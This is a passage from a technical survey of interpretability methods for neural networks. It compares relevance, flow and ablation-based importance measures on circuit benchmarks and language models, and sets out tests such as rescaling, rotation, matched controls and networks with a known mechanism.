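The normalised relevance measure solves the problem of local thresholds by multiplying shares along a path. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, call a path that visits one neuron per layer a walk. Its relevance is

$$R(n_0,\dots,n_L)=R(n_L)\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}R(n_{\ell-1}\mid n_\ell),\qquad R(i\mid j)=\frac{h_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k h_k w_{kj}}.$$

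Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to neuron $j$ in the next layer. This is the simplest of several rules for calculating the shares. The relevances of all walks add up to 1, and the relevance of any group of neurons is the total relevance of the walks that pass through it, so scores from different layers are on the same scale.

Shares can be negative, so the measure can represent opposing contributions. In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, $y=h_1-h_2$. At the input (2, 1), the neurons contribute 3 and −1 to the output of 2, so their relevances are 1.5 and −0.5. The formula for information flow routes would give 1 and 0, even though silencing $h_2$ raises the output from 2 to 3. At (1, 0), however, the contributions are 1 and −1, so they sum to zero and the shares are undefined. Xiong and colleagues assume that the sums are positive.

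They checked the measure against ablations. For neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ in different layers, the joint contribution to an output $f$ is

$$C=f-f_{\setminus i}-f_{\setminus j}+f_{\setminus i,j},$$

where the subscripts show which neurons they removed. In a small MNIST classifier, relevance had a correlation of 0.95 with this quantity. Simply adding up the relevances of the separate neurons gave 0.46.

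The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the two measures are closely related by definition. In a ReLU network without biases, if $j$ is in the last hidden layer and stays active when $i$ is removed, $C$ equals $h_i w_{ij} w_j$, where $w_j$ is the weight from $j$ to the output. The relevance of the pair is this product divided by the output. Apart from this scaling, the two can differ only when removing one neuron switches the other on or off. The correlation fell to 0.45 for combinations of a pixel and two neurons, which give more opportunity for switching. In VGG16, a much larger image classifier, it was 0.53 for pairs of channels and 0.40 for pairs of clusters, where two simpler methods reached 0.33 and 0.34.

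Xiong and colleagues tested the normalisation on a recurrent network trained on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the label. The normalised measure correctly assigned by far the highest relevance to step 80, while the same rule without normalisation gave exploding values at the earliest steps.

The measure has not yet been applied to a language model. Attention multiplies weights by values, so applying the measure would require choosing how to divide relevance between them. One existing rule assigns all of it to the values, which would again leave out the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name mover heads attend.

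### Scores on a common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues tested information flow routes alongside other methods on four tasks and four language models. Each method ranks the edges of the computation graph, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt and measures

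$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component replaced. $f = 1$ means the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. A useless ranking should score about 0.75, because $f$ might stay at 0 until the circuit includes half the edges but must reach 1 when it includes them all.

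The last column concerns a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit. It gives the probability that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Gemma-2, names | Llama-3.1, names | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
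| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.28 |

Routes did much better than chance on GPT-2 small, the model in which Ferrando and Voita had compared them with the circuit, but far worse than attribution patching. On the same task in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, they did worse than a random ranking. A second metric, the area under the curve of $f$, should be about 0.25 for a useless ranking, but it was 0.09 in Llama-3.1. A value that low is possible only if some circuits had a lower logit difference than a model with every component replaced.

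Attribution patching has two advantages here. It applies gradient attribution to the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, with the counterfactual prompt as the baseline:

$$(a_u-a_u')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts and $a_v$ is the receiver's input. The difference removes whatever the prompts have in common, and the gradient keeps only what affects the choice between the answers. Routes do neither, so edges that the model uses for any text can crowd out those specific to the task. The test also favours methods that use counterfactuals, since it uses counterfactuals itself.

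The adaptation may also have made routes less accurate. Importances add up to 1 at every node, so they can't be compared across the graph, and Mueller and colleagues had to build the circuits by a greedy search from the output. They also scored only the original prompt. Subtracting the scores for the counterfactual prompt, as Ferrando and Voita did, might improve the result.

Routes were more competitive on arithmetic, where the area under their curve was 0.89, compared with 0.55 for plain attribution patching and 0.99 for the version with integrated gradients. In the small transformer, they also ranked the edges of the known circuit about as well as either version. This may be because that transformer learned only the indirect-object task, so it had few general-purpose contributions to mistake for the circuit.

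Interventions can also mislead. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can mispredict the effect of removing many together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well.

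## How to test a measure of importance or flow

Exact patching intervenes on the model directly, yet it ranked the edges of one known circuit worse than chance, so no single check can establish that a measure finds the parts that matter. The easiest check is to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes, and see whether the measure gives the same result. This requires neither data nor a known circuit.

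### Rescaling a neuron

Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3. Multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by 10 makes the activation ten times larger, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Dividing the outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change, so the network's output stays the same for every input. But the neuron's strength, the sum of its weights, rises from 2 + 3 = 5 to 20 + 0.3 = 20.3.

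Weight decay partly justifies using node strength. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, so among all equivalent versions of the neuron it favours the one where both weights are $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ and the strength is 4.90. In a network that training has balanced in this way, strength is informative only because it increases with the product of the two weights, which is 6 in every version, so it is simpler to compute the product.

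Rescaling also affects some measures that correct for the size of the weights. To find the weight basin, Lin and colleagues add noise in proportion to the spread of a whole weight matrix. This corrects for rescaling a whole layer. But in a layer of 200 neurons with similar weights, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 10 raises the spread of the matrix by 22%, so the other 199 neurons receive 22% more noise. The basin would probably shrink even though the network computes the same function. Adding noise in proportion to each weight would avoid this.

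Moon's proposed importance score changes more drastically. In his first example, the last neuron has a share of 0.01. In a ReLU network with the same Jacobians, rescaling that neuron by a factor of 10 would raise its share to 0.39, close to the leading neuron's 0.41. The Hankel singular value would not change.

Message flow, the measure of Venkatesh and colleagues, passes the rescaling test for neurons but fails it for edges. Rescaling doesn't change the information an activation carries about the message. But an edge's flow also depends on its weight, so rescaling multiplies the flow on incoming edges by 10 and divides the flow on outgoing edges by 10.

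Shilov and colleagues' comparison of several scores in Llama 3.1 8B shows how much invariance matters in practice. Llama's MLP neurons are gated, and one can rescale them through one of their two weighted sums. Activation size alone, which changes under rescaling, gave communities that covered few texts. Multiplying it by the length of the neuron's output vector makes the score invariant, but raised coverage only from 2.72% to 2.74%. Gradients alone did better than both, although they aren't invariant. Activation times gradient, which is invariant, did best. An invariant score can therefore be nearly useless, and one that isn't invariant can still work in a particular trained model. When it does, its success depends on how training happened to scale the neurons, so it may not carry over to another model.

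### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation mixes the coordinates of the residual stream but preserves lengths and angles. A transformer computes the same function if one rotates everything that its components write to the stream and reverses the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. Normalisation steps that only divide by the vector's length don't interfere. If they also subtract the mean or multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, one must first fold these operations into the neighbouring matrices.

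The rotation cancels before it reaches the neurons inside an MLP, so their scores stay the same. Measures based on distances and angles between whole states also stay the same, but measures that single out coordinates change. The table covers both tests. A dash marks measures defined for networks without a residual stream.

| Measure | One neuron rescaled | Residual stream rotated |
|---|---|---|
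| Node strength | Changes | – |
| Rank probability distribution | Same | – |
| Sample basin | Same | – |
| Weight basin | Changes | – |
| Lyapunov exponents of the whole network | Same | Same |
| Moon's importance score | Changes | – |
| Controllability times observability | Same | – |
| Activation times gradient, for MLP neurons | Same | Same |
| Correlation between stream coordinates (hubs) | Same | Changes |
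| Membership of functional networks | Same | Changes |
| Mutual information with fixed bins | Changes | – |
| Message flow | Same for neurons, changes for edges | – |
| Synergy of attention heads' output norms | Same | Same, but a change of basis inside a head can alter it |
| Information flow routes | Same | Changes |
| Normalised relevance | Same | – |

Rank statistics pass the rescaling test because multiplying all of a neuron's local fields by 10 doesn't change their order. Correlations pass because they divide by the spread of each variable.

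A measure that fails the rotation test may still reflect something real, because training can make certain axes special, as with the extreme activations in a few coordinates of language models. Repeating the hub experiment of Zheng and colleagues in randomly rotated coordinates would show whether the hubs depend on such axes. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, rotation would spread a single value of 100 over all 896 coordinates, typically about 3.3 in each. Removing the nine best-connected coordinates would then remove very little of the original value. If accuracy still collapsed, extreme values on single axes could not be the cause.

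### What replaces a removed activation

What an ablation measures depends on the replacement value. Researchers use four main kinds:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resampled ablation uses the activation from another input, such as a counterfactual prompt.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm to performance on the task, which has to be learned.

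Zero is a natural choice for a neuron that is usually off, but some units never come near zero when the model runs normally. Setting these units to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training. When Qin and colleagues zeroed three units in Gemma-7B, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.98 to $6.25\times10^{21}$. Guessing uniformly among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 256,000, so the damaged model gave the correct tokens far less probability than uniform guessing would. Losing information need not raise perplexity this much, because a model with no information could still guess uniformly.

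An average can also be a value the network does not normally produce. In the modular-addition transformer, the numbers from 0 to 112 lie on circles. The average of all the points on a circle is its centre, where no number lies, and zeroing both coordinates gives the same point. Resampling replaces one number's point with another's. If the network is adding 100 and 50 modulo 113, replacing the point for 100 with the point for 3 should change the answer from 37 to 53. This tests what the activation represents, whereas moving it to the centre tests only whether the network needs it. But resampling only one coordinate can still produce a point off the circle, so units that work together need replacements from the same input.

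Mueller and colleagues prefer counterfactual values because the component would take them on some input. They also tested how the choice of replacement value affects attribution patching. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the distance between circuit and model was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. In Llama 3.1, it was 0.01 with counterfactual values and 0.04 with means. Part of this advantage arises because the benchmark itself uses counterfactual values. On the small transformer with a known circuit, where the evaluation requires no ablation, means did slightly better than counterfactual values (0.78 compared with 0.73; higher is better).

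Qin and colleagues took the opposite approach from optimal ablation. They scaled the critical activations by various factors, found that complete removal did the most damage, and gave that as a reason to use it. The most harmful replacement suits a search for vulnerabilities, but it is the worst choice for studying what the units contribute, because it adds the most damage unrelated to the information they carry.

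### Compensation after a removal

Removing a component can also do too little damage, because other components make up for it. Let $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1)$ and $y=h_1+h_2$. When $h_1=1$, $h_2$ is off and the output is 1. Setting $h_1$ to zero turns $h_2$ on, so the output is still 1. Setting $h_1$ to zero while holding $h_2$ at its original value of 0 lowers the output to 0. Ordinary ablation gives the total effect of $h_1$, and ablation with $h_2$ frozen gives its direct effect. A large gap between the two effects is a sign of compensation.

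The backup name movers in GPT-2 small behave like $h_2$, since their effect appears after the main name movers are gone. The six "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B show a milder form of this behavior, since removing any one of them makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues kept only the group and the always-on neurons in the relevant layers. Removing the group's members in layers 5 and 14 then raised the average divergence from the original prediction from 0.06 to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20. They call this "redundant voting" and conclude that a group can be necessary even if no single member is.

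Qin and colleagues found an even sharper threshold in a 70-billion-parameter model, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 after they masked the first of three critical units, 0.46 after they masked the first two, and 0.000005 after they masked all three. They propose that the units form a tightly coupled circuit in which the remaining units can partly compensate for the masked ones.

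Normalisation could produce a similar threshold without any such circuit. Suppose three coordinates of a stream have size 100 and the other 893 have size 1. Dividing by the root-mean-square size shrinks the small coordinates by a factor of 5.9. Removing one large coordinate multiplies the normalised size of the small ones by 1.2, removing two multiplies it by 1.7, and removing all three multiplies it by 5.9. The last removal has by far the largest effect, although the three coordinates never interact. Holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation would distinguish the two explanations.

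### Random, matched and untrained controls

Most studies compare their chosen units with random ones, which is a weak test because most units in a large model do little on any given input. When Shilov and colleagues ablated six random neurons in place of the "an" community, most predictions hardly changed. Their shuffled communities are a stricter control, since they preserve each community's layers and size and how often each neuron occurs. These shuffled communities still covered nearly three tenths as many texts as the real ones. The real communities are clearly better, but comparing them only with random neurons would have greatly overstated their advantage.

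Controls for hubs and critical units should match them in layer, component type and activation size. Qin and colleagues averaged ten random selections but do not describe any matching. They did find that, in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, masking the ten top-ranked neurons on the input side of the MLPs raised perplexity only from 18 to 40, far less than masking the three critical units did. The weakness is therefore on the output side, but masking other output units with equally large activations might do the same damage.

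To run a matched test on a set of nine hubs, the experimenter draws 99 other sets of nine from the same layer with similar activation sizes and ablates each set. If the hubs do more damage than all 99, the chance of that result under random selection is 1 in 100. Sometimes no match exists because the hubs are the only coordinates with extreme values. Selection then can't separate being a hub from having extreme values, so the experimenter has to change one of these properties, for instance by holding the coordinate at its usual value.

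Applying a measure to an untrained network shows how much of a pattern comes from the architecture. In the 784–200–200–10 network used to study grokking, PyTorch's default initialisation draws each weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the receiving neuron. If a neuron's degree is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights, it starts at about 21 in the first hidden layer and about 7 in the second. A list of the neurons with the highest degree would therefore contain only first-layer neurons before training.

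Lin and colleagues provide such a baseline for the rank probability distribution. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, the distribution was flat before training, steepened early in training and then flattened again, so measuring it only at the end isn't enough. The synergistic core described by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues passes this test because it was absent from Pythia-1B at the start of training.

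### Networks with a known mechanism

In a trained model, even a thorough circuit analysis may miss components. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building the mechanism themselves. The following network computes exclusive-or and includes one neuron that does nothing:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1+5x_2),\quad y=h_1-2h_2.$$

The table scores the hidden neurons over the four possible inputs. Degree means the sum of a neuron's correlations with the other two.

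| Measure | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node strength | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Degree in the co-activation graph | 1.82 | 1.63 | 1.82 |
| Mutual information with the output (bits) | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Average of activation times gradient, absolute value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answers out of four after zeroing | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first three measures rank the useless neuron first or tied for first, and $h_2$ last, although the network can't compute exclusive-or without $h_2$. So none of the three can replace a test of a neuron's effect. The example doesn't show that they fail in the same way on large models, where few neurons have outgoing weights of exactly zero.

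Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, applies the same idea to transformers by converting a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. However, compiled weights look unlike trained ones. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), instead provides transformers trained to implement a prescribed circuit. Mueller and colleagues took the same approach for their small transformer with a known indirect-object circuit.

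Of the methods they ran on it, only information flow routes measure flow without interventions or gradients. This method scored 0.71, while the best method, another version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Random rankings should average 0.5 but got 0.44 here, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

Researchers have tested the dynamical measures in a related way, using tasks that allow only one kind of solution. Feng and colleagues used disc images that forced their network to fold its inputs, and Sussillo and Barak used a three-bit task that required eight stable states. We know from such tasks what the network must do, but not which of its neurons do it.

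Anyone could apply the harder test to hubs or synergistic heads. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the benchmark's circuit track accepts importance scores for each component as well as finished circuits, and its leaderboard remains open. A ranking of whole components would be at a disadvantage, because the benchmark counts each component as all of its outgoing edges. On the known circuit, plain attribution patching scored 0.30 for components and 0.73 for edges. This disadvantage is also informative, since a component can matter for a task through only one of its connections.

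### Prediction, damage and explanation

A measure may predict how well a network performs, identify units whose removal harms the network, or help explain how the network computes an answer. Many studies present these three different achievements as evidence of the same thing.

Graph probes and neural capacitance belong to the first group. Prediction is useful on its own, for example in choosing which model to fine-tune, but it doesn't identify causes, because a by-product of training can predict accuracy just as well as the mechanism that produces it.

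The clearest case of damage comes from masking critical units, which reduced three models with about 70 billion parameters to a score of zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, from mathematics to following instructions. Because every ability failed at once, the result doesn't show what the units contribute to any of them. The abstract reports a rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-parameter model, but in the paper's results that rise belongs to Gemma-7B, and the 72-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 10 to about 22,000. Qin and colleagues cite outside support for the basic finding from Yu and colleagues (2025), who found single weights in the same MLP matrices that can cripple a model.

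A search for units whose removal hurts performance also misses units whose removal improves it. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right answer, so a list of helpful heads would omit them even though they are part of the explanation. Mueller and colleagues therefore give each circuit two scores, one for how well it performs and one for how closely it matches the full model, including any components that work against the answer.

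To test an explanation, a researcher writes it as an algorithm with named variables and looks for where the model stores one of them. In two-digit addition, the variable might be the carried digit, which is present in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If the researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying the stored value from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

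Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry with a method that learns the best direction from examples. Even at the best layer, Gemma-2 gave the predicted answer in only 35% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 65%. When the method searched for the answer to a multiple-choice science question, the figures were 94% and 99%. Either the method failed to find the carry, or these models don't add the way people learn to at school. An explanation that makes such exact predictions can fail, and researchers can use the failure to decide where to look next. A hub or a synergy rank alone doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give.

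### Checks so far

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce. The table compares the measures by this standard. In general, the measures that researchers have tried on the largest models have the weakest checks against a known answer. The last column lists tests or related findings beyond the original study, and some may exist even where it has a dash.

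| Measure | Closest check against a known answer | Largest model | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank probability distribution | Fold in the disc images (tests the mechanism, not the statistic) | 23-layer MNIST classifiers | – |
| Attraction basins | None; compared with the timing of grokking | 23-layer MNIST classifiers | – |
| Fixed points | Three-bit memory task | 1,000 recurrent neurons | Sentiment networks, by a group that included Sussillo |
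| Stability of looped layers | Small models with a preset spectral radius | Looped language models such as Huginn-0125 | – |
| Trajectories across layers or tokens | None | Llama, 70 billion parameters | – |
| Controllability times observability | None; deletion of state channels | Mamba2, 2.7 billion | – |
| Node strength | None | Small image classifiers | – |
| Neural capacitance | None; accuracy after fine-tuning | Pre-trained image models | – |
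| Graph probing and hubs | None; accuracy after ablation | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | – |
| Functional networks | None; accuracy after masking | ChatGLM3, 6 billion | – |
| Neuron communities | Addition neurons (tests the attribution, not the grouping) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | – |
| Critical units | None; perplexity after masking | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Related result for single weights, by Yu and colleagues |
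| Neural Information Flow | None | Small classifiers | – |
| Message flow | Biased decisions on synthetic data | MNIST classifier with 30 hidden neurons | – |
| Synergy of attention heads | None; accuracy after adding noise | Language models including DeepSeek V2 Lite | – |
| Information flow routes | Indirect-object circuit | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Mueller and colleagues, with mixed results |
| Normalised relevance | Sequence task with one decisive step | VGG16 | – |
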